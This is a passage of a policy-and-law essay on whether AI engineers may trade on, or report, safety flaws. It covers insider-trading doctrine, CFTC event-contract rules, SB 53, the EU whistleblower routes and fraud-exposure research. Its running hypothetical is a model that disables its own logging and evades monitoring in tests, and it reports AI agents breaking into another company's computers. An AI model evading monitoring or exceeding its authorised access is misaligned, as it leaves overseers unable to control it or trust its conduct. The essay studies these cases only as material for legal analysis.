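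An internal market can also create legal problems. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that after a clear forecast of failure, a company with listed shares might have to restrict its employees' trading or tell investors early. A price could become evidence in court. Suppose the conditional contract stood at 28 cents on the day the chief executive approved the release, and a severe incident followed. The victims' lawyers would have a dated record showing that the company's own staff had put the risk at more than one in four.

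An engineer's email or a failed test report could be just as damaging, as Boeing found with its employees' messages about the 737 MAX. The fear of creating evidence is therefore a reason to avoid written warnings of every kind, and a company that avoided them all would learn very little about its own products. A price that stayed at 2 cents might help the company's defense if it could show that well-informed staff had been free to trade.

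Berg advises finding a sponsor senior enough to keep a market running when middle managers object. For a safety market, that probably means the board, because the chief executive may want the release as much as anyone. If the board alone could close a market, and had to record its reasons, a product manager couldn't quietly end one the week its price rose.

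## When trading on a safety concern is illegal

In American law, whether an engineer commits fraud by trading on a company's confidential information often depends on whether the company permitted that use. Engineers have this permission when they trade in the company's internal market, but usually not when they trade in public markets. No federal statute defines insider trading. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 contains a similarly broad ban on fraud. Judges have decided case by case what counts as insider trading under these rules.

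A trader who knows more than the other side of a trade and stays silent commits fraud only by breaking a duty to somebody. Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer in New York, deduced the names of takeover targets from documents he handled and bought their shares. In Chiarella v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold to him.

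### Selling the employer's shares

Company insiders, including ordinary employees, owe a duty to the company's shareholders. If they hold material nonpublic information, meaning undisclosed information that a reasonable investor would consider important, they must either disclose it or not trade. Engineers can rarely publish their employer's test results, so in practice they have to avoid trading. The rule also covers shares in private companies, so OpenAI staff could break it by selling their shares to a private investor.

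Whether a safety concern is material depends on a calculation much like the one for an expected fall in the share price. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a case about secret merger talks, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh both the probability of an uncertain event and its likely size relative to the whole company. The Court set no minimum, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the 1.2% expected loss from an incident in the earlier example is material. If the incident then happened, a jury might doubt that the warning had seemed unimportant.

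Insiders may therefore trade on concerns too small to interest investors, but not on the ones most likely to move the price.

The penalties are large compared with the likely gains. An employee who sells $100,000 of shares before a 15% fall avoids a loss of $15,000. A court can make the employee hand over that sum and pay a penalty of up to three times as much, for a total of up to $60,000. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

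The rule applies only to people who buy or sell. An engineer who had planned to buy more of their employer's shares can legally decide not to. Decisions like this may have helped lower Thiokol's share price, but a few cautious employees would not visibly affect the share price of a company the size of Anthropic.

### Trading on somebody else's secret

James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was secretly planning to bid for Pillsbury, the food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when the client announced its bid. O'Hagan wasn't a Pillsbury insider and owed no duty to its shareholders. But in United States v. O'Hagan (1997), the Supreme Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information. Lawyers call this misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to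 the person it came from.

The Court added that someone who tells the source about a planned trade doesn't deceive the source, so the trade isn't fraud under section 10(b), though it may still be disloyal. A developer could therefore remove the misappropriation problem by permitting its staff to trade. For event contracts, this is close to Hanson's proposal to let each firm decide. Permission wouldn't be enough for trades in the developer's own shares, because the employees would still owe a duty to its shareholders.

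The misappropriation theory can also cover shares in a company that the secret isn't about. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a maker of cancer drugs. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company, and within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar drug company. Incyte's shares rose by about 8% when the deal became public, and he made about $107,000. In 2024, a jury in SEC v. Panuwat found him liable for insider trading, and the judge imposed a penalty of about three times his profit.

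Medivation's policy forbade staff to use its confidential information to trade in other listed companies, and the SEC relied heavily on that wording. The SEC also argued that Panuwat's confidentiality agreement and his general duty as an employee barred the trade, so a narrower policy might not have saved him. He appealed, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Still, an AI engineer whose employer has a broad trading policy would be unwise to assume that only the employer's shares are off limits.

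### The analyst who exposed Equity Funding

In March 1973, Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance and investment company Equity Funding of America, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Secrist said employees had already taken similar charges to regulators, who had done nothing. He urged Dirks to check the story and make it public.

Dirks went to the company's headquarters in Los Angeles. Senior managers denied the fraud, but some employees confirmed it. He also pressed the *Wall Street Journal*'s bureau chief there to publish the story, but the journalist doubted that such a huge fraud could have gone unnoticed and feared a libel suit.

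Neither Dirks nor his firm traded the shares. But he discussed the allegations openly with clients and other investors, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million worth. The price fell from $26 to less than $15 in about two weeks, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the stock on 27 March. California's insurance regulators then seized the company's records and found evidence of the fraud. The *Journal* published its story on 2 April.

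The SEC decided that Dirks had helped his clients trade illegally, but because he had also helped to expose the fraud, it only censured him. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the censure by six votes to three. The Court held that a person who receives a tip inherits the insider's duty only if the insider broke that duty by passing the information on, and the recipient knew or should have known it. The test for whether the insider broke the duty is whether he personally benefited from the disclosure. Secrist had received no money and had meant to expose a fraud, so he had not broken his duty and Dirks had not inherited one.

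Equity Funding is a better precedent for market warnings than Challenger or Boeing. The share price fell by more than 40% before the fraud became public, and regulators acted while The Wall Street Journal was still hesitating to publish the story. But the investors who sold had heard the allegations from Dirks, who had interviewed employees to check them. The fraud also concerned the company's own accounts, which matter far more directly to shareholders than a flaw that might harm a customer.

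The ruling protects an insider who passes on a concern without personal gain, and generally protects the people who receive it and trade on it. Because the Court's test depends on personal benefit and doesn't require the insider to expose a crime, the same reasoning could apply to a safety flaw that breaks no law.

The Dirks ruling wouldn't have let Secrist sell his own shares before calling Dirks. It also doesn't protect an insider who leaks for money or for a reputation that will bring in money later. The Supreme Court confirmed in Salman v. United States (2016) that a gift of information to a friend or relative who trades also counts as a personal benefit, so an engineer who asks a brother to place the bet is no safer than one who places it personally. Dirks settled only a question of securities fraud, so an employer could still sue an engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

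Dirks's clients avoided losses by selling shares to people who didn't know about the fraud. Justice Harry Blackmun argued persuasively in his dissent that this harmed the buyers, even though Secrist's motives were good.

### How the law reaches event contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures and swaps markets and claims authority over event contracts. Its Rule 180.1 copies much of the SEC's Rule 10b-5. In *Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig*, Selig (2026) gave Congress the text of a March speech in which David Miller, the agency's enforcement director, explained how the rule applies to prediction markets.

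Miller rejected the claims that insider trading is legal in these markets and that it is useful because it releases information. He said a trader breaks Rule 180.1 by knowingly using material nonpublic information in breach of a duty to its source. A confidentiality agreement can create that duty. As an example, he said that trading on the expected date of a "highly anticipated product release" could break the law, and much of the suspicious betting on OpenAI would fit that description.

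According to Miller, the duty to shareholders is unlikely to apply in these markets, because they exist partly so that businesses can protect themselves against risks they know about. A farm cooperative that sees its harvest failing may trade on that knowledge. Miller said traders are "absolutely entitled to trade on" material nonpublic information that they "rightfully own".

Because the test logs belong to the developer, Rule 180.1 wouldn't stop it from using them to bet on its own model's withdrawal, but the engineer who produced them could be prosecuted for the same bet. The developer would still have to obey exchange rules and the law against manipulation. It could break that law by selling "yes" contracts on a withdrawal to keep their price falsely low, as in the earlier example.

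Miller also said the agency wouldn't spend its resources on trivial cases. An engineer who spends $1.51 on ten contracts probably faces more risk from their employer than from the CFTC.

Older CFTC cases mostly involved staff who exploited their employers' trading plans. Jon Ruggles, for example, ran an airline's fuel trading while secretly placing the same trades in accounts in his wife's name, and made $3.5 million. Applying the rule to a bet on a news event is newer, and not everyone accepts it. The lawyer Tamara de Silva argues in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (2026) that the rule isn't ready for this use.

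### The soldier and the Google engineer

Two prosecutions in New York may settle some of these questions. Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, bet about $34,000 on Polymarket on outcomes related to the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he placed the bets after he began helping to plan the operation, and made more than $400,000. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that he had signed a nondisclosure agreement. He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information, and his trial was due to begin on 7 December.

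The commodities charge depends on whether the contracts were swaps. Under federal law, swaps include contracts that pay out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reports that at an October hearing a defense lawyer called the bets "gambling, not hedging" and said that Maduro's removal had no direct economic result. Judge Margaret Garnett asked about Venezuela's oil wealth. She also said that the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information, and that the swap was "just part of it".

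Prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" and say they would qualify as swaps even under a test from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The trial court left that question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

An AI engineer who traded on the withdrawal of a major model would find this defense harder to use, because a withdrawal has obvious commercial consequences for the developer and its customers. A contract on whether a model disables its logging in a laboratory test would be easier to describe as a mere bet.

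The wire fraud charge doesn't depend on the definition of a swap, but prosecutors have to show that the defendant took property. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* raises the question of whether secret military plans count as property. Company secrets usually do, because in Carpenter v. United States (1987) the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as its property.

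However, trading on inside information may not be fraud if the information has no commercial value to the company. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the fraud conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at the online marketplace OpenSea who had bought digital artworks just before the site featured them. The trial judge had wrongly allowed the jury to convict even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. Test results that would scare off customers probably have commercial value to an AI developer, but an engineer's private worries may not.

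Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer accused of betting on the company's search rankings, faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The complaint, quoted by ABC News, describes Google's data as "commercially valuable", possibly to avoid the outcome in Chastain. On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The judge doesn't appear to have ruled by 6 December.

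That defense may be stronger for Spagnuolo than for Van Dyke, since who becomes the year's most-searched singer has fewer economic consequences than the fall of a government. Lawyers at Akin suggest in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that the case could also clarify how far American law applies to trading abroad. The answer would matter to an engineer in London who bets on an offshore platform.

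### Contracts that may never be listed

The CFTC can also bar contracts from the market if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar and it considers them contrary to the public interest, under a statute quoted in Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook*. A 2011 rule covers the five named subjects but doesn't define them.

On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a replacement rule on event contracts (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), it swaps blanket bans for a two-step public-interest test. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026).

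A contract on a model's withdrawal involves none of the listed subjects, but contracts on the worst outcomes might. A bet on whether terrorists will use an AI model to make a weapon involves terrorism. A bet on whether AI agents will break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might involve unlawful activity, although it is unclear how the CFTC would treat a break-in that no person ordered.

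The withdrawal contract may face a bigger obstacle in the rule that exchanges can list only contracts that aren't easy to manipulate. Miller singled out contracts that depend on one person or a small group, and only a few managers decide whether to withdraw a model. A contract that pays if an independent laboratory publishes a failed test would be easier to defend.

A contract about a single company may also be a security-based swap if the event directly affects the company's finances. The SEC regulates these swaps, and ordinary people may trade them only on a registered securities exchange. The more directly a contract measures the damage a flaw would do to Anthropic, the more likely it is to be a security-based swap, and the less likely it is that the public can trade it on Polymarket or Kalshi.

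State gambling laws add further uncertainty. In July, a federal judge in New York refused to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts, adding to a split among the courts (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*). The CFTC responded in October by proposing to write into its rules its claim of exclusive authority, including over contracts on sports, politics and culture (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

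Congress could go further. The Death Bets Act, which several Democrats had introduced by March, would ban contracts linked to death, war or assassination, according to Catenaa's *CFTC Moves to Set Rules for Expanding Prediction Markets*. The act would presumably rule out a contract on how many people an AI accident kills. A bill that Representative Ritchie Torres introduced in January would stop federal officials from trading on government secrets. Neither bill appears to have become law by 6 December, and neither was aimed at employees of private companies.

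### Rules of employers and exchanges

An exchange may stop an engineer who trades on a safety concern before a prosecutor gets involved. Kalshi searches social media, employment records and other public information for links between its customers and the events they bet on. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and said it had passed that number in the first three months of 2026. In June it began requiring employment details for some bets (Washenko, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, 2026).

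An engineer could lie about their job or use another exchange, but trading anonymously is getting harder there too. From 29 January 2027, a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). A false answer about employment would also be useful evidence that the trader knew the bet was wrong.

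An employer's rules can support a prosecution as well as a dismissal. OpenAI's ban on using confidential information in prediction markets, for example, helps a prosecutor show that an employee who bets on such information has broken a duty. A developer could also ban its staff from betting on any contract about AI. That would be simpler to enforce, because nobody would have to prove what an employee knew, but it would also exclude staff who merely understand the technology better than most gamblers do.

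### Four engineers with the same concern

Suppose four engineers at a publicly traded developer have seen the logs of the model disabling its monitoring. All four have signed confidentiality agreements, and the release is six weeks away.

| What the engineer does | Main legal issue | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the employer's shares | Duty to shareholders under Rule 10b-5 | Illegal if the flaw is material to the company |
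| Sells a supplier's shares | Misappropriation under Rule 10b-5 | Illegal if the flaw is material to the supplier and the engineer owed the employer a duty not to trade on it |
| Buys a contract on the model's withdrawal | Misappropriation under Rule 180.1; wire fraud | Probably illegal, though courts are still deciding which contracts are swaps |
| Tells a journalist and trades nothing | No trade and no personal benefit | Not insider trading, but may breach the confidentiality agreement |

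The engineer who sells a supplier's shares has the best argument that the information was immaterial. Suppose the developer accounts for a fifth of a chipmaker's sales and would cut its orders by a quarter after an incident, costing the chipmaker 5% of its sales. If the flaw raises the chance of an incident by eight percentage points, it lowers the chipmaker's expected sales by only 0.4%. The argument would be weaker if the engineer had also learned that the developer was about to cancel those orders.

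The logs are almost certainly material to the event contract. If the contract trades at 5 cents and anyone who had seen the logs would put the chance of a withdrawal at 30%, the logs imply that it is worth six times its price. A test result that might be too minor to matter to a shareholder would matter a great deal to anyone on the other side of this bet. Public prediction markets could reveal the concern more clearly than the share price would, but the engineer would also have less of a defense for trading there.

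An engineer who talks to a journalist can't take any reward for it. Taking money for the story, or agreeing that a friend will sell shares before publication, would create the personal benefit that Secrist lacked. The journalist can't trade on the story before it is published, either. The defendants in Carpenter included a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who had leaked his forthcoming columns to traders for a share of the profits. Different laws govern whether the engineer is protected against dismissal.

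After the story appears and investors have had time to absorb it, insider trading law would no longer stop the engineer from trading on what the story revealed. But the engineer may know more than the journalist printed, and still couldn't trade on the rest.

### How European Union law differs

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans trading on inside information by anyone who knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information, however they got it. The ban applies even if no one breached a duty and the person who leaked the information gained nothing. If Secrist had called a European analyst today, his disclosure might have been unlawful, and the clients who sold would probably have broken the law despite his good motives. The regulation treats disclosures for journalism separately and takes press freedom into account.

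European law also forbids people to cancel an order because of inside information they learned after placing it, which American law generally allows. It requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as possible, unless they have a legitimate reason to delay and the delay won't mislead the public. American companies have no such general duty. If a flaw were serious enough to affect the share price, the European disclosure rule might make it public without any help from traders.

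These rules cover financial instruments traded on European venues. An event contract may count as gambling instead, which each country regulates for itself.

### The price of excluding insiders

Glosten and Milgrom's model gives a rough idea of how much these laws protect ordinary traders and how much they delay the market's warning. Suppose a ban cuts the share of informed traders in a withdrawal contract from one in ten to one in a hundred. With a starting estimate of 5%, the gap between the buying and selling prices shrinks from 1.9 cents to 0.2 cents, so ordinary traders lose much less to people who know whether a withdrawal is coming. But if one is coming, it takes about a hundred times as many trades for the price to give the same warning.

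For most contracts, it is worth getting information later to reduce gamblers' losses. Learning the year's most-searched singer a week late does no real harm. But when a dangerous model is about to be sold, the delay could do far more harm than adding a cent or two to a gambler's losses. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for safety than for most subjects people bet on.

Protecting confidences can also help developers catch flaws, besides protecting the people who would lose those bets. If staff could freely trade on test results, a developer would have good reason to show the results to fewer people. Suppose it cut the number of engineers who review each model's logs from twenty to five. The public might get a more informative price, but fifteen fewer people would have a chance to notice the flaw. How developers would respond is a guess, but a company already nervous about leaks seems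 more likely to restrict access than to tolerate the trading.

A developer also has a weaker claim to secrecy when it is hiding a danger from its customers than when it is planning a takeover, as O'Hagan's client was. That is a good reason to let the engineer warn people, but a much weaker reason to let the engineer sell shares to someone who hasn't been warned. Under Dirks, American insider trading law roughly follows this distinction, since the engineer may disclose the danger without personal gain but may not trade first.

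The law also allows some well-informed people to trade. MedSec had examined St. Jude's pacemakers as an outsider, so Muddy Waters could bet on MedSec's findings without using information stolen from the company. An independent laboratory that found a flaw in an AI model on public sale could do much the same if it hadn't promised the developer confidentiality. But in the six weeks before release, independent testers usually can't examine the model, and most people who know about a flaw aren't allowed to trade on it.

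## Reporting a concern compared with trading on it

An engineer who bets on a hidden flaw is probably breaking the law, while one who reports it may have legal protection. That protection has large gaps, because most whistleblower laws cover people who report crimes or broken rules, and a developer can sell a dangerous model without breaking any law or rule.

### Who may report what

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to fitting the engineer's case. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing certain dangers, and from using a contract to prevent the disclosure. A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes an engineer who tests models but not a product manager who reads the same logs.

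The developer's activities don't have to break any law, but the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that they pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that switches off its own logging might meet the last condition. But if the engineer expects the flaw to cost a group of hospitals $200 million, the concern falls below the threshold. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

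Covered employees may report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or customers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with directors at least once a quarter. If a release is six weeks away, a developer could meet the quarterly deadline and directors could still receive the report after the release.

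If the developer retaliates, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomes the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights.

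Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, which SB 53 punishes with fines of up to $1 million. If the developer has promised in its framework to hold back any model that tampers with its monitoring, releasing the engineer's model would be illegal, and the product manager could report it too. But the developer writes the framework, so it can limit what counts as a violation by promising less.

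The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more kinds of people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They must be reporting a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a model with a known flaw may be a breach. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The directive has protected people who report concerns about the act from retaliation since the same day, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

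The AI Office accepts reports through an online tool meant for people working with AI providers (CADE Project's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). The tool encrypts reports and lets staff ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them (Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The directive also protects some people who go to the press, such as those who reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

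The tool may be too slow for the engineer. The AI Office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, and feedback at three months would arrive about seven weeks after the release. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool but might get little protection. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, compares this with American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them (Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

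No US federal law is written for this situation. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or "AI violations". It would cover current and former staff who disclose either lawbreaking or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office. The failure-to-respond category would include many dangers that break no law, but it might not cover a flaw that the engineer's managers haven't heard about, since they can't have failed to respond to it.

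Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed it still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, and it doesn't appear to have become law by 6 December.

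### Extra protection at a listed company

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It also requires the board's audit committee to accept anonymous complaints, but only about accounting and auditing. A flaw in a model is not an accounting or auditing matter, so the engineer would need to show that the company had misled investors about it.

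The SEC also pays for tips. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. If an employee's tip had led to Boeing's $200 million settlement over the 737 MAX, that employee could have received $20 million to $60 million. Tips about private companies also qualify, and people can send them anonymously through a lawyer.

Under an SEC rule, a confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop someone from going to the agency. In April 2022, the SEC announced settled charges under that rule against the co-founder of a Las Vegas technology company, according to a blog run by Columbia Law School. On the same blog, Alexander Platt wrote that the few dozen staff at the SEC and CFTC don't sift through the huge number of tips that come in.

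The award depends on a penalty, which requires a violation. Suppose Anthropic told investors, accurately, that its models might evade monitoring, and then released a model that did so in 40 of 1,000 runs. An SEC lawyer might find no violation, and the engineer would then get no award for a warning that could have prevented serious harm.

### How speaking up has gone

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI and criticized it could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered little protection. Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June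 2024.

A more recent case is harder to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that coworkers notice this.

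Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who quit in September, made his concerns public. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work and said it had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

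Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Three other senators, from both parties, were negotiating an AI safety bill, and people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it (LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). A change in a contract's price seems very unlikely to have that effect.

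But Coxon offered a disputed judgment about the whole industry and didn't reveal a particular flaw. Readers can weigh that judgment but can't check it. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

He also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave them up. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up money makes a warning more believable, much as placing a bet does, and everyone could see who had done it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which might have given him a motive to criticize Anthropic, but he had criticized both companies.

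Some employees want advice before they decide whether to say anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential documents. The engineer could ask how serious it would be for a model to disable its logs under certain conditions, without naming the model or the company. The service is probably most useful for disputed judgments, where the engineer may be wrong. It doesn't warn the public or protect anyone's job.

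### Who exposes corporate fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives a better idea of how reporting compares with trading. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought it to light. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's board or managers did.

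| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Short sellers did almost as well as employees, but the researchers counted them generously. They credited a short seller whenever short interest in the three months before the exposure was unusually high compared with the previous year, even if the press had named someone else. Because short sellers also usually worked from outside the company, the study supports letting outsiders bet against a company more than letting employees do so.

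Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around a fraud's exposure, with few signs of abnormal falls in the two weeks before. Karpoff and Lou found short sellers building their positions over 19 months, so informed people may have been trading long before these frauds came out. But anyone watching only the price in those last two weeks would usually have had no warning.

Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers hid their identities. The Sarbanes-Oxley protections don't seem to have helped, since employees' share of cases fell from 18% before the act to 13% after it. There are too few cases to show that the act made things worse, but the drop is consistent with the argument in *SOX and Whistleblowing* (Dworkin, 2007)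 that the act's protection was largely illusory.

Money seems to work better. People who expose fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Rewards didn't seem to attract false accusations, because a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than in other industries.

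The study describes Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, who tried almost every route to profit from valuable information but had no legal way to earn much from it. He sold Dynegy's shares short but stopped when he realized he was violating insider-trading rules. He gave information to a short seller, who paid him nothing, and to a lawyer, who gave him a small consulting contract. A newspaper refused to pay him, and the government wouldn't hire him as a consultant.

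Fraud is easier to expose than a safety flaw because it is illegal by definition, leaves false figures in the accounts and gives shareholders a reason to sue. A count of exposed frauds also omits undiscovered ones, so it can't show how often employees stayed silent.

### Macey's case for letting whistleblowers trade

In *Getting the Word Out about Fraud* (2007), the law professor Jonathan Macey argues that the law treats people like Beatty inconsistently. It protects whistleblowers but punishes people who trade on the information a whistleblower might disclose. Macey sees no functional difference between whistleblowing and such trading, since both bring misconduct to light. He thinks trading will often work better because it is more credible and doesn't depend on an efficient government.

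The second reason is strong. Platt's description of the SEC and CFTC suggests that many tips go unread, and investors acted on the Equity Funding story after regulators had ignored it.

Macey's point about credibility applies less well to AI. A bet is credible if others know that the person placing it has inside knowledge and stands to lose money. But the engineer would have to hide both facts to avoid being fired, so outsiders would see only an unknown account betting on an unlikely outcome. A report with the test logs attached is easier to believe, even if it is anonymous.

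*The whistleblower rules and insider trading* (Ribstein, 2011) adds two arguments for trading. The change in share price would determine how much the information was worth and therefore the whistleblower's reward, so officials would not need to calculate one. A fall in the share price might also prompt honest executives to investigate, whereas SEC awards encourage staff to bypass the company. Ribstein was writing about fraud, which usually lowers the share price when it comes out. A flaw that mainly endangers people outside the company may hardly affect the price, so whistleblowers would earn the least from some of the most important warnings.

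Macey would still ban blackmail, because a blackmailer who gets paid keeps the misconduct hidden. The same objection applies when a company proposes the deal. OpenAI's old exit terms let departing staff keep their shares in return for silence, and the public would have learned nothing from anyone who accepted.

### An engineer with $2 million in shares

Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of the developer's shares and believes there is a 40% chance that the company will have to withdraw its new model for safety reasons. A contract on the withdrawal costs 5 cents. For $5,000, the engineer can buy 100,000 contracts, which pay $100,000 if the withdrawal happens. The expected gain is $35,000:

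0.40 × $100,000 − $5,000 = $35,000

However, a public report would lower the shares by 15% and cost the engineer $300,000. Even a winning bet would cover less than a third of that loss.

Staying silent also has a financial cost if it leads to a withdrawal, which we can suppose would lower the share price by 15% too. Suppose that if the engineer instead reports the flaw internally, managers fix it before release and the delay lowers the share price by 3%, as in the earlier example.

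| What the engineer does | Expected change in shares | Profit or loss on the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | −$120,000 | none | −$120,000 |
| Bets and stays silent | −$120,000 | +$35,000 | −$85,000 |
| Reports publicly | −$300,000 | none | −$300,000 |
| Bets, then reports publicly, forcing a withdrawal | −$300,000 | +$95,000 | −$205,000 |
| Reports internally, and managers fix the flaw | −$60,000 | none | −$60,000 |
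| Bets, then reports internally, and managers fix the flaw | −$60,000 | −$5,000 | −$65,000 |

On money alone, the engineer should report internally if managers are likely to listen. If they ignore the report, going public would cost the engineer $180,000 more than staying silent. That would change only if a withdrawal cut the share price by more than 37.5%. Share-based pay therefore encourages staff to warn their managers but discourages them from warning anyone else.

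The bet makes going public $95,000 less costly, which supports Macey and Ribstein, but it also weakens the reason to report internally. Without a bet, the engineer is $60,000 better off reporting internally than staying silent. A $5,000 bet shrinks that advantage to $20,000, and with any bet above $7,500, staying silent leaves the engineer better off. A market that encouraged public warnings could therefore reduce the internal reports that get a flaw fixed fastest.

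Few engineers could place the full bet at 5 cents. In a market run by Hanson's automated market maker with *b* set to $10,000, spending $5,000 would push the price to about 42 cents and buy only about 26,000 contracts, for an expected gain of about $5,500.

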